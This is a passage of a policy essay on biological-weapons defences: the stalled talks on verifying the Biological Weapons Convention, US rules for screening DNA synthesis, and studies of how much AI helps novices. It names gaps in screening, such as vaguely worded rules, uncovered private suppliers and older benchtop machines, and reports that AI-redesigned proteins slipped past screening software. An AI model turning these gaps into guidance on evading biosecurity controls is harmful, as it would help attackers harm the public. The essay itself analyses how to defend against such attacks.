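The talks stopped because the group worked by consensus, which gave each member a veto. Several delegations wanted to continue without American agreement, according to CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections, and on to the Meeting of States* (2025). The group's rules didn't allow this, and members didn't negotiate on verification for the next two decades.

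### Four years of talks about talks

In 2022 members set up a working group to strengthen the convention and put verification back on the agenda. The group also covers scientific advances, national laws, confidence-building reports, help for countries that are attacked, cooperation on peaceful research, and the treaty's finances and institutions. Members gave it 15 meeting days a year and asked it to finish before the end of 2025 if possible. Like the Ad Hoc Group, it decides by consensus.

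It missed that target. When the seventh session closed in December 2025, delegates had agreed on only about half of the draft final report. The annual meeting of all members followed three days later. The BWC Meeting of States Parties' *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025) records that delegates could not agree on a programme of work or rules of procedure. The meeting was planned for three days but ended on the first.

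In February 2026, delegates clearly agreed that the next review conference, in 2027, should create another working group, specifically on compliance and verification, but disagreed about what it should discuss. The United States wanted it to concentrate on the articles that ban the weapons and require their destruction. Many others wanted a wider scope, in some cases including the article on peaceful cooperation. Delegates also argued over whether to mention "possible legally-binding measures". Members had accepted that phrase in 2022, but the United States was still raising questions about the term in August 2026.

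The August session made more progress. Dutch-led consultations produced wording, based partly on the treaty's own prohibitions, for the list of topics that later verification talks might cover. Delegates accepted almost all of this wording, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), and by the end of the session they had agreed, at least informally, on 93.5% of the whole draft. But if the full report fails, no government has to stand by the parts it accepted.

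The remaining 6.5% includes some of the oldest disputes. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes a continuing argument over transfer controls, in which some governments want easier access to biological materials and technology while others insist on their right to refuse it. Much the same conflict worried the United States in 2001. Most delegations broadly support the draft, but Iran and Russia have raised objections in recent sessions, and either could block it.

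UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, has scheduled the tenth session for 7–11 December 2026, the last five working days before the group's mandate runs out. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, has warned that the process could collapse without an agreement. Even an agreement would leave the BWC without an inspectorate, because the verification text only sets up further talks. The group's chair has suggested that the 2027 conference put some of its decisions into effect immediately, because members might otherwise have to wait until the next conference, in 2032.

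### The American proposal for AI verification

In September 2025 President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the BWC with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The proposal was a surprise because the US government had resisted verification for more than twenty years. Russia called the idea brilliant. Fluegel argued that other members should treat the speech as a political opening, even though no specialist expected AI to solve the verification problem on its own.

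The United States did little to follow up on the idea. It submitted no working paper on it for the December talks, according to The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), but it held a lunchtime event in Geneva on 15 December. The flyer, *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), listed "What exactly is AI?" among the questions for discussion. In the main speech, State Department official Thomas DiNanno suggested that AI could help governments prepare their confidence-building reports, flag worrying research and monitor supply chains. He discussed verification itself only at the end, and did not connect it with AI.

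Some of these uses are sensible. Software could translate the yearly reports, compare them with scientific papers and trade records, and flag inconsistencies. That would improve on the current system, in which nobody has the job of reading all the reports. But software can't tell whether a building contains what its owner says it does. Inspectors would need the right to enter and look, and governments haven't agreed to that. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* says the proposal "cannot create a verification regime that the convention has not yet agreed to".

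### Has the ban worked anyway?

Biological weapons have not become as widespread as many people feared. CBW Events calls this an underlying success and gives the BWC much of the credit. No government today openly claims to have a biological arsenal or a right to build one, whereas nine states have nuclear weapons and several boast about it. Officials who want a biological weapon must hide the work from their own scientists and public as well as from foreigners, and one defector can expose it, as the Soviet case shows.

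It is unclear how much of this restraint comes from the treaty. Patrick and Barton note that many strategists thought biological weapons had little military value, because a disease can infect the attacker's own side. President Richard Nixon gave up the American programme in 1969, before the convention existed, and called the weapons' effects unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable. If generals mostly didn't want the weapons, even a weak treaty would have looked successful. Patrick and Barton add that more precise biotechnology could make the weapons more attractive, in which case the past record would be a poor guide to the future.

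The record is also incomplete. In 1985, a count of known biological arsenals would have missed the largest one in the world. The lack of open proliferation is good evidence that the ban influences what governments are willing to admit, but weaker evidence about what they do in secret.

The Convention's lack of an inspectorate matters less to the argument about AI safeguards than people often assume, because it mainly helps governments, which have their own experts. Domestic law is the main barrier for individuals.

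### Who watches the laboratories?

The BWC requires each member to prevent biological weapons work on its territory, and a 2004 Security Council resolution requires every state to have laws against terrorists acquiring such weapons. Governments decide how to meet both requirements, and their laws and enforcement vary widely.

American controls are among the more detailed. A laboratory that wants to hold a pathogen or toxin on a government list must register, accept inspections, keep records and have its staff checked against security databases. Britain also requires laboratories to tell the government if they hold listed pathogens, and the police can demand better security. These rules can stop a stranger from getting a sample from a registered laboratory. They do less to stop someone from getting one in a country with lax rules or collecting the organism from nature. Synthetic DNA may offer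 another way round the rules, depending on how well suppliers check orders.

Insiders are another problem. In 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American politicians and journalists, killing five people and injuring seventeen. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at a US Army laboratory with authorised access to the bacteria. He died before any trial. The government tightened its checks on laboratory staff afterwards, but background checks mostly identify people who have already given cause for concern.

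Governments also oversee some experiments because the results could be dangerous even if everyone involved means well. In July 2026 the White House published a policy that ends federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, which makes a biological agent more dangerous. The policy also cuts off money for some research abroad and expands independent review of risky studies, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers*. Jay Bhattacharya, director of the National Institutes of Health, said researchers, their institutions and their funders would be accountable for assessing and reporting high-risk work.

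The policy works mainly through grants, so it should have the most influence over scientists who depend on federal money and describe their plans truthfully. That makes it better suited to preventing accidents than to stopping deliberate misuse, since somebody planning an attack won't submit a proposal for review.

The policy still allows researchers to design new forms of biological agents entirely on a computer, unless the project involves what the policy calls an entity of concern. The restrictions apply once a proposal includes plans to make a dangerous design in the laboratory. This spares a great deal of harmless research, and a design on a screen can't infect anyone. But federal reviewers will usually have no say over the design stage, where AI tools are most useful. For now, the White House has asked a group of government agencies to monitor developments in computer-based design.

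## How well is synthetic DNA controlled?

Scientists usually turn a digital biological design into physical material by ordering DNA. They send a supplier a sequence of letters that stand for nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA and RNA, and the supplier makes the molecule and ships it. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* describes these suppliers as one of the few points where digital knowledge of biology must pass through another party before it becomes a physical capability.

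Screening DNA orders has an advantage over AI safeguards because it doesn't depend on where the customer got the sequence. The supplier sees the order whether the customer copied the sequence from a published paper, got it from a chatbot or designed it with an open-weight model that has no safeguards, whereas an AI developer sees only the users of its own products.

The same industry also opened a gap in older controls. Someone who can order genetic material no longer needs direct access to the natural organism, as HHS's *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers and Users of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (2023) explains. Locks and registers at laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens don't stop such a person. In 2002 researchers made poliovirus chemically, which showed that gene synthesis could be misused and prompted companies to start working on safeguards, according to *The Evolution of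 the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026).

Checking DNA orders closes off one important route to a biological weapon, but some work never passes through a DNA supplier. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, points out that scientists can alter DNA in many ways without making it from scratch, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of an article in *Science*. Someone who obtained synthetic DNA would also still need to do difficult laboratory work to turn it into a weapon.

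### How a supplier checks an order

Synthesis screening begins with software that compares the ordered sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins. The software flags any sequence of concern, a stretch of DNA or RNA linked to something dangerous. A flagged order may still be legitimate, because a vaccine laboratory may have a good reason to order part of a dangerous virus.

In Gammack's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, an executive at a DNA supplier describes what happens after an order is flagged. Staff investigate the buyer, the buyer's institution and the intended use. They may fill the order, hold it while they ask questions, or refuse it. If they still suspect something, they can report the order to the authorities.

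The last step is keeping records, which doesn't stop an order but lets investigators find out later who bought what. Reporting a refused order matters more immediately, because if a supplier refuses an order without reporting it, the customer can try another supplier.

Screening costs money. Gammack says it delays some orders and occasionally makes a company turn away business, while a competitor that skips the checks may win the sale. Free software helps only with the first step, since someone still has to call the customer and judge whether the answers make sense.

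### From voluntary guidance to a condition on grants

According to Epstein and colleagues, private organisations developed the first screening software in the mid-2000s for suppliers to use voluntarily. The US Department of Health and Human Services followed with draft guidance in November 2009, which received 22 responses. The final version, *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers of Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA* (2010), came out the following October and was also voluntary.

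Many of the larger suppliers joined the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group with a common screening protocol based on government guidance. Gammack, whose company screens its orders, considers the protocol useful but calls the arrangement "largely an honor system". Members promise to behave responsibly, but a supplier that hasn't promised this can still sell DNA.

HHS widened its advice in 2023 to cover RNA as well as DNA, and users as well as suppliers. *Synthetic nucleic acid screening*, a page from ASPR, the HHS office responsible for emergency preparedness, summarises the recommendations. HHS advises everyone who passes on a sequence of concern to verify that the recipient is legitimate and keep a record of the transfer. It advises makers of benchtop synthesisers, machines that produce DNA in the customer's own laboratory, to check both their customers and the sequences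 the machines are about to make.

On 29 April 2024, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) tied federal funding for the life sciences to following the advice. According to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, researchers who received this funding had to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesis machines only from companies that followed the framework. But a company qualified by attesting to its own compliance, for example in a statement on its website, according to Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Key policies*. It could also choose its own screening software.

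On 5 May 2025, President Trump issued an executive order on the safety of biological research that told agencies to revise or replace the framework. They missed the order's deadline by 15 months. In the meantime, it was unclear whether the framework still applied. ChinaTalk wrote that the administration had "nixed" it, while Ram (2026), in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, treated it as still in effect. A stricter standard in the framework, due to begin on 13 October 2026, would require suppliers to detect sequences with dangerous functions, even if they don't resemble anything on a government list. Ram noted that eleven days before that date, the government had still not issued the guidance meant to explain how.

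### The national policy of November 2026

On 5 November 2026 the White House replaced the framework with the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening (NSTM-6). NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the policy's main provisions, which take effect in stages over 340 days and will all be in force in October 2027.

| | 2024 framework | November 2026 policy |
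|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Recipients of federal life-science funding | Recipients and subrecipients of federal life-science funding |
| How a supplier qualifies | It attests to its own compliance | It becomes a certified "Adherent Supplier" |
| Screening software | The supplier's choice | A screener that the government has verified |
| What suppliers screen | Each stretch of 200 nucleotides, with changes due in October 2026 | Every order of 50 nucleotides or more |
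| Benchtop machines | Rules on their sale | The machine must also refuse any job that a verified screener hasn't authorised |
| Reports | Suppliers report suspicious orders | Screeners also report flagged orders directly to authorities such as the FBI |
| Records | Suppliers keep relevant records | Suppliers keep records for at least eight years |

The most important change is that somebody other than the supplier will test the checks. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, will run adversarial tests on both screeners and suppliers. It will also write the standards and maintain the list of sequences of concern and the algorithm for identifying them. Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford University, considers the move from voluntary to verified screening a real advance, according to 王.

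The rule on benchtop machines also covers DNA that customers print on their own machines, which a supplier cannot detect even if it screens its orders perfectly. Under the policy, the machine must receive authorization before each job, and NIST must verify the conditions for the limited offline use that the policy allows.

Refusing an order could be more useful if the supplier also reports directly to the FBI. One supplier may see only an odd order from an unfamiliar customer, while an agency that receives reports from several suppliers can notice that the same person keeps trying. NIST will set common timelines and procedures for these reports, but the policy can't guarantee that anyone will act on the reports.

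Penalties apply to institutions that receive federal money. The government can treat a violation as a breach of the False Claims Act, which prohibits defrauding the government. An institution can lose its funding immediately and remain ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. Universities therefore have a strong reason to watch what their laboratories buy. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), expects this to create a lot of work for biosafety officers.

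### Buyers and machines outside the rules

The policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. Agencies are supposed to apply it in a way that encourages screening of all orders, but NTI finds no mechanism for enforcing this. Suppliers that sell to both universities and private customers may find it simpler to screen everybody, but those with only private customers have little reason to pay for screening.

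This limit is awkward for a security measure because scientists with federal grants already answer to employers and ethics committees and have careers to lose, while a person planning an attack can buy DNA without applying for a grant. The policy would hinder that person mainly by changing how suppliers treat all their customers. Esvelt hopes it will do so, and he welcomes the policy as a start that makes misuse harder.

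He also objects on technical grounds that some of the wording is vague and that the 50-nucleotide threshold leaves room for evasion. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) of Sentinel Bio, a non-profit with a DNA security programme, call the policy a big step but say that laboratory advances have made screening for gene-length DNA insufficient on its own. Sentinel Bio is supporting work on methods that can assess shorter pieces.

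Older machines are another gap. Gronvall notes that the benchtop rules apply only to newly made synthesisers, so those already in laboratories will keep working as before. The policy encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy the machines back, but doesn't require them to. Monrad and colleagues say that, as far as they can tell, nobody works full-time on securing benchtop synthesisers, which let users make DNA without ordering it from a supplier.

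Even in the covered part of the market, controls depend on money that Congress hasn't promised. NIST's duties are "subject to the availability of funding", and Endy points out that the agency has a lot to do in a short time without knowing whether it will get the money. If NIST falls behind, suppliers may get certificates before anyone has tested them thoroughly, or researchers may have too few certified suppliers. A future president could also rewrite the policy, which requires a review at least every four years.

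### What Congress and California have proposed

Only a law could make screening mandatory across the American market. Republican Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act (S. 3741) on 29 January 2026, with Democrat Amy Klobuchar as a co-sponsor. It would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require suppliers to screen orders and customers, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. AEI's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech* adds that the requirement would cover every supplier selling to US customers, with audits and adversarial tests.

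The bill would also create a place at NIST for testing biosecurity tools and order a review of the government's scattered powers over biotechnology. A narrower bipartisan proposal, the Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act, would have NIST develop technical standards.

The House of Representatives has its own bipartisan bill, H.R. 10197. Neither this bill nor Cotton's had become law when NTI wrote on 12 November 2026. NTI urged the sponsors to combine them and pass the result early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. Bills expire when a Congress ends, so the sponsors would have to introduce the combined bill in the new one. NTI wants the combined bill to cover resellers and benchtop manufacturers, including their sales to foreign customers, and to give Commerce one year to write binding rules.

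These proposals have unusual support from the companies they would regulate. Major American suppliers have endorsed a law covering the whole market, and AI company leaders joined an open letter for mandatory screening in June 2026. The suppliers' position is partly self-interested, because companies that already pay for screening would like their competitors to pay too. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, lists regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to suit itself, among the risks. This risk is a reason to have NIST write the tests, but it is only a weak argument for leaving screening voluntary.

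California lawmakers proposed similar requirements in Assembly Bill 1864. Gammack credits California for acting, but fears that differing state laws would be hard to administer and easy to avoid. Customers can order from another state as easily as from their own.

### Suppliers in other countries

Buyers can also order from abroad. Britain's science and technology department, DSIT, has published *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers*. Responsible companies can follow such guidance, but careless ones can ignore it, as American suppliers could ignore the 2010 HHS guidance.

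The European Commission went further in December 2025 by proposing binding biosecurity duties for suppliers as part of a Biotech Act. The proposal needed approval from the European Parliament and member governments to become law. Hopkins also describes an initiative in New Zealand, and argues that American rules could spread screening without a treaty because foreign suppliers want to sell to American customers. The November policy gives those suppliers some incentive to screen, but only for sales to federally funded laboratories. A law covering every sale in the United States would give them a much stronger incentive.

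China is the most important country outside these arrangements. It has about 34% of the world's DNA suppliers, according to ChinaTalk, though its share of orders may be quite different. ChinaTalk argues that US rules alone would reduce the risk but not eliminate it, because customers could order from suppliers in more permissive countries. It recommends that the United States and China discuss screening in their talks on AI.

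Screening might be easier for the two governments to agree on than limits on AI models. It costs AI developers very little, and neither country has much to gain from letting strangers buy dangerous DNA. It is also easier to check, at least in principle, because a government or a neutral body can place test orders and see whether suppliers fill them. The Biological Weapons Convention has no comparable check for vaccine factories. But a test order placed across a border without the host country's consent could look like smuggling or espionage, so the governments would need to agree on testing first.

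### What happens when somebody tests the checks?

The best-known test of the software appeared in *Science* in October 2025. A team led by Microsoft researchers used AI tools to redesign 72 proteins of concern into more than 70,000 variants, then ran the variants through screening programs that suppliers use. The programs did not reliably detect them. The researchers worked with the companies on a fix before publishing, and the updated programs caught, on average, about 97% of the variants judged most likely to keep their original function.

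Nobody made the proteins. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* notes that the researchers ran the tests entirely on computers and didn't show that the designs would be dangerous. The remaining 3% is therefore a miss rate for a particular set of predicted variants, not an attacker's chance of success, which also depends on whether the protein works, whether the supplier investigates the customer and whether the attacker can do the laboratory work.

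The study is encouraging about repair, because the companies shipped their updates before the flaw became public, much faster than governments have repaired any of the treaties. But an update helps only if suppliers install it, and the design tools will keep improving. In August 2026 *Science* published work in which AI designed the complete genomes of 16 working viruses. The viruses infect only bacteria, and the research may help to develop treatments, but it also suggests that software which mostly looks for resemblance to known threats will have to check stranger sequences in future. Hindustan Times argues that somebody must pay for regular updates and for checks that they work, and proposes that India sell this upkeep as an affordable service to laboratories at home and in poorer countries.

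AI agents could weaken the rest of the process too, as the ABC-Bench results suggest. Monrad and colleagues think such agents may make many current screening protocols inadequate without further patches. Their organisation has made DNA security one of its main programmes, but they accept that screening could eventually become less robust than they had hoped, and say they would then give it lower priority.

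AI may also help control synthetic DNA. Homeland Security News Wire lists a report on Radical Numerics, a start-up that says its model can identify both natural and AI-engineered pathogens without an internet connection. This is the company's own description of its product, but if independent tests confirmed it, such a model might suit benchtop DNA synthesizers that work offline.

Tests of software reveal little about what suppliers do with a flagged order. Finding out requires placing real orders. In 2023, with the FBI's knowledge, researchers at MIT, including Esvelt, ordered pieces of a dangerous influenza virus from 38 suppliers. They reported in 2024 that 36 of the suppliers, or about 95%, had shipped them.

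That figure is alarming, but it comes from one set of orders by one group of scientists. Some suppliers may have noticed the sequences and decided that the buyers were legitimate. An anonymous buyer might have had less success, and suppliers may have tightened their checks since. Even so, the test measured whether dangerous material would arrive in the post, which the software study could not. NIST's adversarial tests of suppliers could regularly provide more evidence of this kind.

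### Is "weak oversight" still a fair description?

As of late November 2026, the new policy is only weeks old, its full requirements don't take effect for almost a year, and the law still lets a supplier with private customers sell synthetic DNA without screening. Anyone deciding today how strict an AI safeguard should be has to account for how suppliers operate now.

From October 2027, oversight will be much stronger for some buyers than for others. A university laboratory with federal grants will have to use a certified supplier, whose software and staff NIST can test, and the university will risk its funding if it breaks the rule. That would be fairly strong oversight. In one respect it would be stronger than the controls on chemical precursors, which depend heavily on sellers noticing suspicious customers but include no comparable programme to test the sellers. A private buyer will still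 face only the checks the supplier chooses to make.

For someone who can choose among suppliers, the careless ones matter more than the average. Monrad and colleagues want more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90% to identify sequences of concern in realistic tests. Suppose the world just reaches the first target, and that 90% of the suppliers that screen would stop a dangerous order. Then 72% of all suppliers would stop it, and an order sent to one at random would get through 28% of the time. If refusals had no consequences, a person who tried three suppliers at random would have a chance of

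1 − 0.72³ ≈ 0.63

or 63%, of getting at least one order filled. If the first refusal brought a visit from the FBI, the chance would stay close to 28%. This assumes that the outcomes are independent, which they wouldn't be if several suppliers used the same software. Still, it suggests that the reporting rule may do as much good as better detection, and that even an ambitious target for 2030 would leave a pass rate far above the 1% of the well-defended domain in the earlier example.

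The calculation also assumes that the buyer doesn't know which suppliers are careless. Monrad and colleagues therefore include "strategic ambiguity" among their goals, meaning that official policies and published information shouldn't reveal which companies might let an order through. This makes sense for security, but it makes it harder to judge whether oversight has improved. NIST may learn a lot about individual suppliers that it can't safely publish, so AI developers outside government might have to set their safeguards using only overall figures, if they get any.

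## Which of these defences would stop a small group rather than a state?

Weapons treaties bind governments, and their inspectors mostly visit places that governments have declared. AI developers, however, mostly justify their safeguards on the grounds that a model could help novices make a weapon. So someone who wants strict AI safeguards in biology because the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors may be citing weak defences against states to justify a safeguard against individuals.

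If governments had accepted the inspection system they nearly agreed on in 2001, a small team in a rented building would not have declared itself, so inspectors would not have planned a visit. If the other defences let through 40% of small groups' attempts and inspectors found one in a hundred of those, the share getting through would fall from 40% to 39.6%, and an AI safeguard against small groups would lose only 1% of its value. These numbers are invented, but any plausible ones give a similar answer. The inspection system might still be worth having because it could expose a state's programme.

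An August 2026 RAND report makes a similar distinction between attackers. According to ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026), RAND's analysts describe six kinds, from a poorly resourced individual or small group to a state whose AI and biology research nearly match America's. Governments may be able to block a lone attacker by cutting off information and materials. They mostly can't block a state, but they can deter it, since it has a good deal to lose. Ideological groups are fairly easy to disrupt but hard to deter. A model's refusal works by blocking people, so it should help most against individuals and small groups.

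AI safeguards may sometimes have to stop a state too. Some recent requests about pathogens to Anthropic's models seem to have come from foreign state laboratories, according to Enikos' Greek account of *New York Times* reporting. The lack of BWC inspectors matters more in such cases. But a state laboratory that one company turns away can run an open-weight model on its own computers, so the refusal probably does little more than delay it.

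### The same layers against two kinds of attacker

The table compares how well the main layers of defence would stop a state with its own experts and a small group without a state's help. The entries are judgements based on how each control works, since nobody has measured how often either would get past it.

| Layer | Against a state | Against a small group |
|---|---|---|
| Scarcity of fissile material | Slows it for years, but it can build its own plants | Stops nearly everyone who can't steal or buy the material |
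| Guards at nuclear sites | No effect, since the state employs the guards | Strong at well-run sites, and no inspectorate checks the others |
| IAEA accounting and inspections | Good chance of detection, little power to stop it | Indirect: a theft may show up in the records |
| OPCW inspections | Some chance of exposing large-scale production | Almost none |
| Export licences for chemicals | Slow and expose some purchases | Some effect on purchases from abroad |
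| Checks on domestic chemical sales | No effect | The main official barrier, where the chemical is listed and the seller is alert |
| BWC | A ban without inspectors | Works only through national law |
| Registers and staff checks at laboratories | No effect | Hinder outsiders, less so insiders |
| Synthesis screening | Little, since a state can make its own DNA | Useful where the supplier screens |
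| Practical laboratory skill | Has slowed even well-funded programmes | Possibly the largest barrier, though AI may lower it |
| AI safeguards | Little | Useful if no equally good model is unprotected |

Keeping nuclear material scarce and guarded is the one defence that works well against both small groups and states. A small group can't build the production plants that a government can, so it must get the material from somebody who already has it. But thieves need only one badly guarded store, so security at the worst site matters more than average security across all sites. Governments judge the security of their own sites.

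The Chemical Weapons Convention's strongest controls do little to stop private buyers. The Japanese religious group Aum Shinrikyo made sarin in the 1990s and released it on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands. The convention wasn't yet in force, but routine visits to declared factories probably wouldn't have found Aum's. Suppliers who asked why a religious group wanted the chemicals would have had a better chance, as would the police. Governments have since tightened some of those checks, for example through European rules on reporting suspicious purchases, but the United States let its inspections of high-risk chemical sites lapse in 2023.

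Several biological controls apply to individuals, notably laboratory registers and DNA screening, but the registers don't cover every source of pathogens and not every DNA supplier screens its orders. Insiders may also get past these controls. If the FBI was right about who sent the anthrax letters of 2001, the sender worked at a government laboratory and had passed the checks then in place, so neither a border official nor a DNA supplier had any reason to notice him.

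### A resolution aimed at non-state groups

In 2004 the UN Security Council tried to deal with small groups directly by unanimously adopting Resolution 1540. The resolution forbids states to support any non-state actor that tries to develop, acquire or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons (Chair of the 1540 Committee, 2025). States must also pass and enforce laws against such attempts. Because the Council acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which lets it impose duties on every UN member, the resolution binds even countries that never joined the weapons treaties.

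Resolution 1540 also requires states to have domestic controls on the materials themselves. 1540 Compass (2024), a journal devoted to the resolution, describes a duty to secure, account for and physically protect sensitive nuclear, chemical and biological items. On paper, then, biology has the same rules against small groups as the other two domains.

The figures on implementation are less reassuring. By August 2025, 156 states, or about 81% of the UN's 193 members, had given the 1540 Committee a point of contact. This only gives the committee somebody to write to, and a country can have a contact but still have poor laws. In 2022, eighteen years after Resolution 1540 was adopted, the Security Council was still asking some governments for their first report. The committee's chair said in November 2025 that states had made significant progress but full implementation remained a long-term task.

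The committee struggles to do even its modest job. Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation* (2026) notes that in March 2026 it had no chair to give the Council its annual briefing. Diplomats have also complained of a political deadlock over its programme of work and its vacant expert posts. The committee has no inspectors and relies heavily on what governments tell it about their own laws.

Countries with the same duties don't all provide the same protection. A government can't account for pathogens as it can for plutonium, but it can still have them locked up, check the staff who handle them and prosecute people who break the rules. These measures depend on national administration, which is good in some countries and poor in others, and a small group may be able to choose where it operates.

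### Do small groups feel the effects of treaties?

Defenders of verification can argue that treaties protect against small groups indirectly. Members of the BWC and the Chemical Weapons Convention must ban the weapons at home, which gives police and prosecutors a law to enforce before anyone is hurt. A ministry that has listed the country's factories and laboratories for a declaration can regulate them. Governments that trust each other's controls may also share warnings about suspicious buyers more readily.

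State programmes could also supply others with weapons and expertise. A secret biological programme trains people who could later sell or misuse their skills. Inspectors who closed one would remove that danger, which is largely independent of what the government itself intends.

The norm against biological weapons may also hinder a small group, because the group needs other people, such as recruits, suppliers or a landlord, and most of them would be horrified to learn what it was doing. Treaties didn't create that horror, but they probably help to maintain it, especially among scientists, whose training and professional codes treat biological weapons as illegitimate.

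All this is true, but most of it doesn't require inspectors, since the BWC already bans biological weapons, requires members to pass national laws against them and calls for yearly reports. An inspectorate would improve those reports and might expose a state programme before anything leaked from it, which would be a real but indirect benefit against small groups. A narrower form of the objection still holds, which is that the lack of an inspectorate is a poor measure of how easily a small group could get a biological weapon. The state of national laws and suppliers' checks is a much better measure.

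### Practical skill as an unofficial defence

The difficulty of making biological weapons may have stopped more attempts than any defence designed by a government. Much of the work depends on tacit knowledge, which people pick up through practice and from colleagues and find difficult to write down. Adalja (2015), in *What are the Barriers to Bioweapons?*, credits this point to the scholar Kathleen Vogel and contrasts it with a standard story in which organisms are everywhere, techniques keep getting simpler and an attack is only a matter of time. In 2008 a US commission predicted an attack by 2013, most likely with a biological weapon, but no mass-casualty biological attack followed.

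*Barriers to bioweapons* (Ouagrham-Gormley, 2012) makes the fullest case for the skill barrier, drawing on past programmes that include the American and Soviet ones. She found that collecting the relevant information and hiring experts didn't guarantee a weapon. Success also depended on how managers organised the work and whether people shared what they knew. The same problems appeared in South Africa's smaller programme and in Aum Shinrikyo. Ouagrham-Gormley argues that secrecy made them worse, because people who must hide their work can't freely ask for help or compare results.

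Aum Shinrikyo tried both biological and chemical weapons. It had trained scientists, money and far more members than most terrorist groups. Its attempt to spread anthrax in 1993 failed, while its sarin killed people in two attacks. One group's experience can't settle how the two domains compare, but it counts against the view that biology must be the easier route because fewer officials monitor it.

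However, the need for skill offers less protection if an attack requires only ordinary skills. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) object that the term "tacit knowledge" covers very different abilities. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, and a whole procedure in weeks to months, but that diagnosing an undocumented failure takes years of experience. They argue that the simplest routes to harm need only the basic skills, and point to the thousands of students, some still at school, who compete each year to engineer biological systems.

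That argument is convincing for individual techniques but less so for a whole project, because competition teams have teachers, legal supplies and no reason to hide. The need for skill reduces the number of possible attackers, but it doesn't stop the most competent ones. A group with one trained biologist already has much of the skill that a novice lacks, and American universities award more than 130,000 degrees in biology and related fields a year.

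Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety assessments that rely on tacit knowledge as a barrier create a false sense of security. One of their main examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who taught himself enough chemistry to make an explosive. The case shows that a determined loner can learn difficult practical work. But the work was chemistry, so the case casts at least as much doubt on chemical controls as on the skill barrier in biology.

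### Could AI remove this barrier?

A chatbot is an obvious way to lower a barrier made of knowledge. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, says language models can help users troubleshoot and can substitute for knowledge that once took decades of experience to acquire. Ouagrham-Gormley disagrees. According to a George Mason University summary of her views (2024), new tools, including AI, don't overcome the barrier because using them takes new expertise.

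Their disagreement affects the formula for the value of an AI safeguard. An analyst should not count the skill barrier at full strength in q, the pass rate of the other defences, because k, the share of attempts that succeed only because of the model, already covers cases where AI makes up for missing skill. Counting it in q as well could make biology look better protected than its treaty suggests, but only by assuming that the barrier still stops people whom AI has helped past it, who are the people the safeguard is meant to stop. If AI can't teach the skill, k stays small and a safeguard prevents little.

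In most early attempts to measure this, participants wrote plans. In 2024 RAND researchers compared 15 small teams, some with a language model and the internet and some with only the internet, and found no significant difference. Anthropic's trial that year with 30 experts didn't find one either, according to Gupta and colleagues' comparison. Both studies used models that are long out of date.

The result changed with Claude Opus 4 in 2025. Anthropic gave participants up to two days to write a hypothetical plan for obtaining biological weapons. The group using Opus 4 without its usual protections did 2.53 times as well as the group with only the internet, and the group using Sonnet 4, a smaller model, did 1.70 times as well. Último Segundo's *Anthropic bloqueia tentativas de criar armas biológicas com IA* (2026) reports that experts also found fewer important errors in the Claude users' plans.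 The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) cites controlled trials as showing that people with modest scientific backgrounds produce much stronger plans with AI.

They do show that, but someone with a good plan may still be unable to culture cells. The same limit applies to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), the computer-based study that reports the often-quoted figure of 4.16. That figure is an odds ratio; novices' accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%. On one set of long virology questions, AI gave them no advantage.

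### 153 novices in a laboratory

Before 2026, the few trials in real laboratories had ten participants or fewer. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off, and the other 76 to use the internet without AI. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions to work on five harmless tasks that together resembled the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them how to do the tasks. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

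The main test was whether a person completed all three core tasks. Four people in the AI group did so (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The difference is too small to draw any conclusion from.

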